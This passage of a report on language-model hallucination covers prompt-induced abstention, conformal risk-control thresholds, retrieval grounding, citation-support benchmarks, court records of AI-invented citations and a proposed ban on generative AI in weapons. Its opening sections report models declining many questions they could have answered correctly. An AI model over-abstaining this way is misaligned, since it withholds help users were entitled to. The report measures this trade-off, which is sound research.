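When the researchers removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had declined many questions they could answer. But a user who wanted 75% confidence would still have been better off without those answers, so not all the abstentions were mistakes. The results with random words are stronger evidence that the prompt can trigger abstention, because an irrelevant word gives a model no new reason to doubt its answer.

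Prompts can also make abstention more selective. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. Their prompt also included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table compares this prompt on PopQA with a plain question and with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

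| Model | Plain question: coverage / error among answers | "I don't know" instruction | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% / 53% | 29% / 22% | 56% / 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% / 44% | 70% / 33% | 71% / 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% / 68% | 0.2% / 12% | 45% / 52% |

With the simple instruction, Llama abstained on almost every question, while I-CALM kept all three models usable. However, the error rate on answered questions was still high under I-CALM. If *p* is the probability of being right, the announced points favor answering only when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, so *p* must be above 0.7. But none of the three models was right on at least 70% of the questions it answered.

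The models do not seem to use the points to calculate when to answer. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have required more than 99% confidence, but about 42% of the answers it gave were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error to about 29%. Abstaining was then worth far more than any right answer, so the model should have stopped answering, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right. Moon reads the two studies together as evidence that offering a reward for abstaining matters more than the size of the reward.

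In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer, models abstained more often when a system prompt encouraged caution. The researchers doubt that such prompts fix how models reason about uncertainty. They also found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Models do not reliably apply a confidence threshold themselves, but software can apply it for them. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method for choosing the threshold from a sample of graded answers. A hospital could use it, for example, to aim for wrong answers on at most 5% of all questions.

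1. The hospital draws 499 questions at random from those its staff ask. The model answers each one, the software records a confidence score, and a pharmacist marks the answer right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold λ, the software counts the wrong answers with confidence above λ. Call this number W(λ). Raising λ can lower it but never raise it.
3. The software picks the lowest λ for which (W(λ) + 1)/(499 + 1) is at most 5%. Since (24 + 1)/500 = 5%, this is the lowest threshold that leaves no more than 24 wrong answers.
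4. From then on, the software shows an answer only if its confidence is above λ.

The added 1 allows for the model getting the next question wrong. To see why this is enough, suppose we knew the outcomes of all 500 questions, the 499 plus the next one, and chose the lowest threshold that leaves at most 25 wrong answers. If the questions arrive in random order, each of the 500 is equally likely to be the next one, so the chance that the next one gets a wrong answer is at most 25/500, or 5%. The hospital's threshold leaves at most 24 wrong answers among the 499 questions, and so at most 25 among the 500. It therefore can't be lower than the threshold we chose. Raising the threshold never lets more wrong answers through, so the 5% bound holds for the hospital too.

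The proof does not depend on the model's weights, and the confidence scores do not have to be calibrated, because they affect only coverage. Suppose a model would get 25% of questions wrong if it answered them all. If the confidence scores were random numbers, the software could show answers to only about 20% of the questions before the wrong answers shown reached 5% of all questions. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could show about 80%.

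The same method works for other kinds of failure. *CORA* (2026) uses it to limit how often an AI agent that operates a mobile phone takes a harmful action.

### What the 5% covers

The theorem, as stated in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), requires the test questions and the next question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The 5% is an average over both the next question and the random choice of the 499 test questions. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) stresses that this average does not bound the error rate for the one sample a hospital has.

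If many hospitals followed the procedure with the same model and the same kind of questions, and no two confidence scores were equal, their true error rates would average 5%. But nearly half would be above 5%, and about 1 in 20 would be above 6.7%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold can allow only 16 wrong answers among the 499, instead of 24. The method seems to need little data because it controls only the average error rate. For a target of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 999 questions can be enough, whereas the clean test described earlier needs 2,995 because it provides 95% confidence.

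The 5% is also a share of all questions, not of the answers shown. If the software shows answers to only 20% of questions, up to a quarter of those answers can be wrong. The original method can't directly bound the error rate among the answers shown, because that rate can rise as the threshold rises. For example, if 1 of 10 answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes one of the right ones, the error rate goes from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to measures that can both rise and fall as the threshold rises.

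The bound applies to the average error rate, so the rate for a particular topic or user can be higher. If rare drugs make up 10% of the questions and cause all the errors, the model can answer half of the rare-drug questions wrongly and still meet the 5% target. If the mix of questions changes after the test, the guarantee no longer applies even to the average.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim at the error among answers. The user chooses what share of questions the model should answer, and the software sets the threshold to match. The probability that a shown answer is right then follows from Bayes' rule:

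P(right | shown) = P(shown | right) · P(right) / P(shown)

Consider a model that is right on half of all questions but shows its answers to only 40% of them. If the shown answers include 64% of its right answers, then 0.64 · 0.5/0.4 = 80% of the shown answers are right. To raise this percentage for the same number of shown answers, the confidence score must keep more of the right ones. Xu and colleagues base their score on the geometry of the model's activations. They measure how much the parts of the network that store facts contribute at each layer, how far those parts turn the activations towards a different output, and whether the resulting activations resemble those from earlier correct answers.

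Across six sets of questions, 75.0% of the shown answers were right on average, the best result among the methods compared. Users could set coverage anywhere from 10% to 90%, with more errors at higher coverage. An average error rate of 25% among shown answers is much too high for a hospital, although the main tests used a model with only 4 billion weights. The promised lower bound on correctness is also less strict than it looks, because the proof treats the model's accuracy on the sample as its true accuracy.

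### Training a model to abstain or selecting its answers

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding it for answering "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

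In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B to compare such training with a separate answer selector. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged and trained an add-on with 8,000 marked answers to estimate whether each answer was right, then calibrated its scores on 500 other questions. The simplest alternative was a filter based on the original model's own confidence, calibrated in the same way.

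The table averages coverage over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that the researchers did not use for training or calibration.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / error among answers | NQ-Open: coverage / error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% / 42.9% | 57.1% / 74.1% |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6% / 22.1% | 10.0% / 48.5% |
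| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% / 23.0% | 10.7% / 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% / 14.5% | 9.5% / 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector and the confidence filter each answered about 4.5% of all questions incorrectly, but the selector answered about 26% correctly and the filter only 16%. The selector's advantage was greatest at the stricter threshold, where the filter answered only 2 of 2,000 questions.

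Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt alone did. But the differences between the four versions varied too much from one training run to the next to show which choices helped. Terven and colleagues point out that the reward can fail to teach the model when to abstain. Training compares several replies to the same question, and if all of them attempt an answer, changing the threshold changes every reward by the same amount.

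Moon's training experiment exposed a more worrying weakness. After OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, had learned to abstain according to the stated threshold, it answered only 1% of questions at *t* = 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. A threshold in separate software avoids this kind of failure because the prompt's wording cannot override it, although wording can still change the confidence score.

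Selection can fail when the questions change. On NQ-Open, the selector still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The automatic marking had rejected some valid answers, but correcting the cases reviewed by a person did not raise the score clearly above zero. Moon found the same problem with a calibrated confidence filter that was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and did worse than never answering.

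### What abstention costs

Based on Terven and colleagues' results, a model with the threshold only stated in its prompt would give about 450 right and 340 wrong answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. With the selector, it would give about 260 right and 45 wrong. The user would avoid almost 300 wrong answers but lose about 190 right ones, and someone else would have to answer the roughly 690 questions left unanswered.

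The model could have correctly answered many of the questions it refused. Zong and colleagues measured this by making models guess after they had abstained. GPT-5 mini withheld 19% of the answers it would have got right with the I-CALM prompt, compared with 53% with the simple "I don't know" instruction. Amplifying the abstention circuit inside a model had a similar side effect in the experiments described earlier.

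A hospital can send questions the model declines to answer to a pharmacist, but a company that sells a general chatbot usually has nobody to take them. Its customers notice every "I don't know" immediately but may never discover a wrong answer. Stating a penalty for wrong answers in tests would reward caution in the rankings, but it would not make customers more patient with abstentions. Ordinary users also rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so the developer has to choose a threshold for people with very different needs.

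### Whether a conformal threshold is an operating limit

A conformal threshold counts as an operating limit because it comes with stated conditions of use and a bound on errors. If the model and its confidence score stay the same and new questions resemble the marked sample, the average error rate is at most 5%. A hospital can obtain this bound even for a completely opaque model. It should also report the coverage, meaning the share of questions answered, because software that never shows an answer also meets the bound.

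These conditions are much harder to check than a chip's clock speed, because a nurse can't tell from one question whether the hospital's questions still resemble the sample. The hospital can watch for a drop in coverage. If 60% of answers passed the threshold during the test and only 45% pass a month later, something has changed. But coverage can also stay steady while errors increase, if the model answers new questions wrongly with high confidence. The hospital would therefore have to keep marking a random sample of answers for as long as it used the model.

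The limit also applies to the hospital's questions as a group. Every answer a nurse sees has passed the threshold, so the threshold can't help the nurse tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Suppose the hospital wants a stricter limit of 1 error in 1,000 answers, but the model answers 1% of questions wrongly with the highest possible confidence. The software would have to withhold every answer, because those wrong answers would have the same score as the most confident right ones. The hospital would then need a better confidence score, and finding one may require knowing what distinguishes those errors inside the network.

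## Retrieval: tying answers to documents

Retrieval grounding, which engineers often call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can supply facts that the model lacks, whereas a confidence threshold can only withhold answers. Software finds documents related to the question, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The model's weights stay the same, so it can still write a false sentence, but the reader can check it against the documents.

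Retrieval should help most with facts that follow no pattern. A birthday that appears on a single web page is hard for a network to memorise but may be easy for a search engine to find. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of the short SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum given the errors in the benchmark. The smaller GPT-5-mini, without search, got no more than 22% right in the guessing experiment described earlier.

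### From question to checked answer

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease. A retrieval system handles the question in six steps, and each can fail differently.

1. The system turns the question into a search query. If the query leaves out the kidney disease, the search will return the ordinary dose.
2. A search engine returns the documents that best match the query. It may find nothing relevant, or it may find a guideline that a newer one has replaced.
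3. The software cuts the documents into passages and keeps the few that match best. It may keep the dosing table but drop the footnote about kidney disease, so that the passages no longer settle the question.
4. The model reads the passages and writes an answer. It may ignore them and give a dose it learned in training, or fill a gap with an invented figure.
5. The model attaches a citation to each claim. The cited guideline may be real and still give a different dose.
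6. A person or a second program opens the source and compares it with the claim. A checker that reads only a short extract may miss the footnote too.

If each of the first five steps worked for 98% of questions, and the failures were independent, all five would work for only about 90%. Later steps may not reveal an early failure. For example, an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated guideline will pass a citation check.

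Better search cannot fix the fourth step. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) finds that models frequently add unsupported claims or contradict the passages, even when the passages are relevant.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard benchmark to check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. The benchmark's 950 opening questions cover law, research and medicine (250 each) and programming (200). The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half little cited and half very well known. The medical questions come from public clinical guidelines. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

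In law, research and medicine, the researchers ran 100 conversations per field and picked up to five claims at random from each answer, for a total of up to 1,500 per model and field. A claim fails if its source does not exist as cited or does not fully support it. In one failed claim, a model said that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Because programming answers rarely cite sources, a whole programming answer fails if it installs, imports or calls software that doesn't exist.

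| Failure rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average failure rate, from about 60% to 30%, with most of the gain in research and medicine. It did not measurably help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in programming, where failure rates rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

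For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also published the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of claims that are unsupported among those whose source exists as cited.

| Research questions | Source not as cited | Claim unsupported | Unsupported, where the source is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
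| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Search removed most of the faulty references, but about a quarter of Opus's citations to real sources and half of GPT-5.2's did not support the claim. A lawyer or nurse who only checks that a source exists would therefore miss most of the remaining failures.

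The researchers offer two explanations. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they may have cited papers without reading them in full. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read, which are not always the ones an expert would prefer.

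A true claim still fails if it cites the wrong source or one that supports it only in part. In law, a wrong page number counts as a faulty reference, just like an invented case. The questions are also deliberately hard. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on FActScore, an older benchmark that checks long answers claim by claim, the lowest share of hallucinated claims was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. The models tested on HalluHard date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

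### Repeated errors and half-known facts

In law, research and medicine, failure rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new prompt contains the whole conversation. On the research questions without search, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Most wrong references did not recur, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. In programming, failures became less common as users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing one function.

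A limit that a hospital measures on single questions may therefore be too optimistic for long conversations. The hospital could include a maximum number of turns in its conditions of use, and its software could start a new conversation once users reach it.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about artworks and papers the researchers had invented. Others, worded the same way, were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented items and answered wrongly more often on the obscure ones. The researchers hypothesize that invented titles don't appear in the training text, whereas obscure ones appear just enough to encourage a guess. This fits the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the default refusal even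 though the model lacked the fact.

The finding matters for systems that let the model decide whether to search. If a model tends not to search on subjects it has only partly learned, it will skip the search on the questions where it is most likely to guess. It would be safer for the software to search every time.

### When the passages do not settle the question

Search often returns text that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. A careful reader would then decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, examined whether models do the same.

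A set of passages is sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

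The researchers then compared how often models abstained with and without passages.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Added text made all three models abstain less often. Part of this drop is desirable, because the passages answered many of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it helps. Gemini's 100% abstention rate is probably a poor measure of its caution, since a model that declines every question isn't distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

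Even when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Some answers were counted as wrong because the model failed to combine facts from several passages, and others because the source disagreed with the benchmark's answer.

Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. They could often answer from their training, and on yes-or-no questions they had an even chance of guessing correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical formula to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. With the same share of questions answered, this raised the share of answers that were right by more than 10 percentage points in the best case, for a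 Gemma model on questions that combine several facts. On another set of questions, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time, the label brought no improvement.

A hospital might still prefer a blunt rule that the model must refuse to answer whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient. A correct answer given from insufficient passages rests partly on something other than the documents, so a nurse cannot confirm it by reading them. Under this rule the model answers fewer questions, but a nurse should be able to check every answer it does give against the documents.

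Newer models seem much better at noticing when a document lacks the answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) uses 204 questions to test whether models invent a figure that is missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 204 independent questions supports an upper limit of only about 1.5% on the error rate. A missing figure is also easier to notice than a passage that seems to answer the question but applies to a different patient.

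### Legal and medical tests

Companies that sell legal research software were early users of retrieval. In a Stanford study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools from companies such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time. The products have changed since then, so the study is now mainly evidence that a professional database alone does not prevent errors.

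HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the Stanford study, and its lowest failure rate in law with web search was 33%. HalluHard counts individual claims, applies stricter rules to citations and tests general models that search the open web without a legal publisher's database, so this result doesn't mean that legal tools have become worse.

Systems that search many sources and write long reports, often called deep research agents, have similar problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of them. In the first, on 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The second, DRACO (2026), drew 100 tasks from real use of the search assistant Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation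 quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas. The marking schemes for medicine and law carried the heaviest penalties.

In law, even a source that fully supports a claim may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority applies in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and in the relevant court. A model could accurately quote a judgment that a higher court has since overturned. The quotation would pass both of HalluHard's checks, because the judgment exists and contains the quoted words.

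The same difficulty arises in medicine when a guideline has been withdrawn or the advice was written for a different group of patients. Even citing guidelines faithfully is hard. In HalluHard, 29% of Opus's medical claims and 49% of GPT-5.2's failed with web search on. Those models had to find the guidelines on the open web. A hospital that loads its own guidelines into the system avoids that search, but it would have to measure the remaining failures itself.

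### What it takes to check a citation

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much longer than confirming that the source exists. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten HalluHard answers, or roughly five minutes per claim. At that pace, a clean test of 3,000 claims would take 250 hours, rather than the 50 hours estimated earlier at one answer a minute.

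Fan and colleagues therefore automated the work. Their program extracts claims from an answer and searches for each source in up to five rounds. It then opens web pages and PDFs, selects about 1,500 of the most relevant words, and has a language model judge the claim. An older method, SAFE, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays.

| Agreement on | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
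|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's program with the people's agreed verdict | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE with the people's agreed verdict | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading the full text clearly helped, but the program still disagreed with people about 12% of the time on whether a paper supported a claim. The two people disagreed with each other on 7.5% of claims, partly because they had to understand a technical paper before they could judge its support for a claim. A measured failure rate of 30% could therefore be wrong by several percentage points.

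A hospital could run such a checker on every answer and withhold the claims it flags. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker is wrong about 12% of supported and unsupported claims alike. It would flag 264 unsupported claims and 84 supported ones. Of the remaining 652 claims, 36 (5.5%) would be unsupported. That is far below the original 30%, but the hospital would have withheld more than a third of the claims and still be far from a limit of 1 in 1,000.

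### How retrieval changes the limit

Without retrieval, a tester must find out whether each answer is true. With retrieval, the tester can split that question in two. Every false claim either lacks support in its source or repeats something in the source that is wrong for the case at hand, so:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(source does not support it) + P(source supports it but is wrong)

If a hospital can show that at most 1% of claims are unsupported and at most 0.5% repeat a wrong source, then at most 1.5% are false. Wrong sources include outdated guidelines and advice meant for other patients.

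A checker can assess the first term by comparing the claim with the document, without having to answer an open-ended question about the world. The checker doesn't need to know whether the model used the passage or found a citation afterwards, so a hospital can bound this term by testing.

The second term depends on the library. If the system may use only a few hundred approved guidelines, pharmacists can review each one in advance and remove it when a new version appears. They cannot do this for the open web, where two fake papers were enough for chatbots to describe an invented eye disease as real. Even with a reviewed library, the search can still pick a valid guideline that doesn't apply to the patient.

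The formula doesn't cover omissions. An answer can correctly state and cite the ordinary maximum dose and still harm the nurse's patient if it leaves out the lower limit for kidney disease. To catch this, testers must compare the answer with everything in the guideline that applies to the patient, which takes more knowledge than checking a single claim.

For some uses, a hospital could prevent the model from misstating guideline details such as doses. The model would only choose a passage, and software would display the text copied directly from the file. The model would then be unable to summarise or combine documents. It could still show the nurse the wrong passage, and the hospital would have to measure how often that happens using its own questions.

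## High-stakes use: recorded errors and limits on where models may be used

Even with retrieval and a confidence threshold, some false answers will reach users. How much harm they do depends on the number of uses, the error rate, the share of errors that reviewers miss and the severity of those errors. The first three give the number of missed errors:

missed errors = uses · error rate · share missed

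Suppose a model gives a hospital 1,000 answers a day, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Reviewers then miss 4 of the 20 errors. If the staff know that a certain tenth of the questions produces half the errors, they can send those 100 questions to a pharmacist instead. The model then makes 10 errors on the other 900 questions, and reviewers miss 2. Knowing the model's limit therefore prevents 2 missed errors a day, ignoring any mistakes by the pharmacist. Keeping the model off a random tenth of the questions would still leave 3.6 missed errors, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which tenth to avoid.

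The hospital could also use that knowledge to direct its reviewers. If they checked the risky tenth more carefully and caught 95% of the errors there, they would miss 2.5 errors a day in total, and the model could still answer every question.

If 1 missed error in 100 seriously harms a patient, 4 missed errors a day harm about 15 patients a year, and 2 a day harm about 7. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch dangerous errors as often as harmless ones. Suppose 2 of the 20 daily errors are dangerous. At the average catch rate of 80%, about 0.4 dangerous errors a day would get through. If reviewers always miss them because they look plausible, 2 a day get through, even though reviewers still catch 80% of all errors.

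### The record in court

Errors in court filings are easier to count than most because opponents and judges can look up every citation. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Most involve fake citations, but some involve false quotations or real cases that a filing misrepresented. The list generally leaves out mere allegations and does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

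*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the count at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin had recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. When the list held about 1,600 cases, 1,116 came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most cases involve people who represent themselves.

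Review can fail when lawyers rely on the model that made the errors. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a brief that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had written the brief with Anthropic's Claude. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case that ended in a $5,000 fine, lawyers cited rulings that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the rulings that ChatGPT had also made up.

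In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the fine was also for the lawyer's evasive answers when the court asked about the citations. The number of cases has since fallen for two quarters in a row. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, which fits Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent references.

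The fall may turn out smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. His list held 1,455 cases on 17 May. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, courts had by then issued about 1,630 of the decisions now on the list, so it was missing about a tenth of them. Other cases may never be listed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) notes that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed and that judges do not mention every one they notice. Most decisions also come from state trial courts, where they are hard to find.

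### What a count cannot show

Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but we cannot tell without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. The 376 cases in the third quarter would be about 1 in 1,000 if there were 400,000 such filings, and about 1 in 10,000 if there were 4 million.

Use of AI in legal work is probably growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings rose by 20% between the first and third quarters, the 19% fall in recorded cases means that the rate per filing fell by about a third. We cannot tell from the count whether models made fewer errors or lawyers caught more of them. If the count fell because of better checking, a law firm would be wrong to treat the fall as a reason to stop checking.

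Comparisons between tools have the same weakness. According to The Straits Times, the filings on the list came mostly from mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and the data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable. But a widely used chatbot would appear more often even if it were no less reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised tools with retrieval still had error rates of 17% to 33%.

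The count also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. A judge can quickly establish that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that a legal scholar warns the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond hallucinations. Fake citations could therefore become rarer while other errors stay common.

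### The evidence in medicine

A wrong clinical answer is less likely to enter a public record because, unlike in court, no opponent has a reason to check it and no judge has to rule on it. Tests measure how often models are wrong, but usually not what share of those errors clinicians miss. The 34-model clinical comparison described earlier found that many models fail on the same high-risk questions. In HalluHard, 29% of Claude Opus 4.5's medical claims and 49% of GPT-5.2's lacked proper support even with web search. If reviewers caught 80% of these claims, about 6% and 10% of all medical claims would still get through. A hospital using a current model for routine questions should expect lower rates.

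In *Risks in large language models*, last updated in July 2025, Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) concludes that the lack of an explanation for a model's answers makes false ones difficult to detect. This supports the claim that opacity hides errors, but not the claim that it causes them. The directorate attributes the errors to generating text by probability and to gaps or poor quality in the training data. It also calls hallucination an inherent limitation of language models, whereas Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid it by abstaining.

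The directorate recommends a low "temperature" for medical use, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable words more often. This makes answers more consistent, but a model that usually gives the wrong dose will then give it even more often. The directorate also warns that grounding answers in retrieved documents can make staff less alert to a model's remaining weaknesses. In the opening example, suppose retrieval halves the errors from 20 to 10 a day, but reviewers relax and catch only 60% of them. They would miss 4 errors a day, the same number as before.

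A change of setting can also make earlier results misleading. IBM's Watson Oncology, a cancer-treatment system, performed considerably worse in a Danish test than in earlier reports. Danish clinicians said differences between Danish and American treatment guidelines were one possible cause. A hospital that buys a system tested abroad therefore needs to run its own test, even if its patients have the same diseases.

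### Barring generative AI from weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, Cummings proposes banning generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Cummings extends the ban to every system whose failure could injure or kill people.

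Under this argument, uses are ranked by how much harm a failure could do and how unpredictably the system behaves. A robot vacuum cleaner can move at random without hurting anyone, whereas an AI-controlled weapon ranks at the extreme on both. Decisions in war also require judgement about uncertain and possibly deceptive evidence. In 1991, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. A model that invents facts would make such a decision even harder.

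Cummings does not think human supervision would solve the problem. Operators have little time, and too much false information can overwhelm them until they follow the system's recommendations without question, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Operators would then miss the largest share of errors where each error does the most harm.

Self-driving cars provide a comparison. Cummings estimates that false detections, in which a car brakes for an object that is not there, have caused about twice as many crashes as missed objects. Developers may never eliminate such errors, but they could learn when to expect them, which they need to know to set an operating limit. If shadows in tunnels turned out to cause false detections, for example, a car could brighten its headlights there.

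Many of the results behind the proposal are out of date. GPT-4 succeeded in about 12% of planning attempts and 10.3% of route-planning attempts. Its hallucination rate was 28.6% in scientific writing, and ChatGPT's was 58% in legal analysis. Newer models rarely invent references. Cummings also cites hallucination rates of 33% to 79% for OpenAI's newest models at the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now answers only about 5% of AA-Omniscience's hard questions wrongly, but it declines many others. Models have improved less clearly in law, although HalluHard's high failure rates there partly reflect its stricter rules.

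Lower error rates do not refute the proposal, because it depends more on whether anyone can predict the errors than on how common they are. In the PredictaBoard experiments, prediction was too poor to be useful at the low error rates that matter here. A hospital could use statistical limits instead, because next month's questions will probably resemble last month's. Such limits are less reliable in war, because an enemy who discovers which inputs mislead a weapon will supply more of them.

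Cummings acknowledges that waiting for better predictions is a problem, because developers learned how common phantom braking was only after self-driving cars were on public roads, and simulation alone would probably never make a generative system ready for use. A ban could therefore prevent developers from gaining the experience needed to lift it. Cummings proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges where systems can be tested under realistic conditions without endangering the public.

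Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, is less strict about AI in weapons generally, recommending "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans". The paper still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

### A written domain for each application

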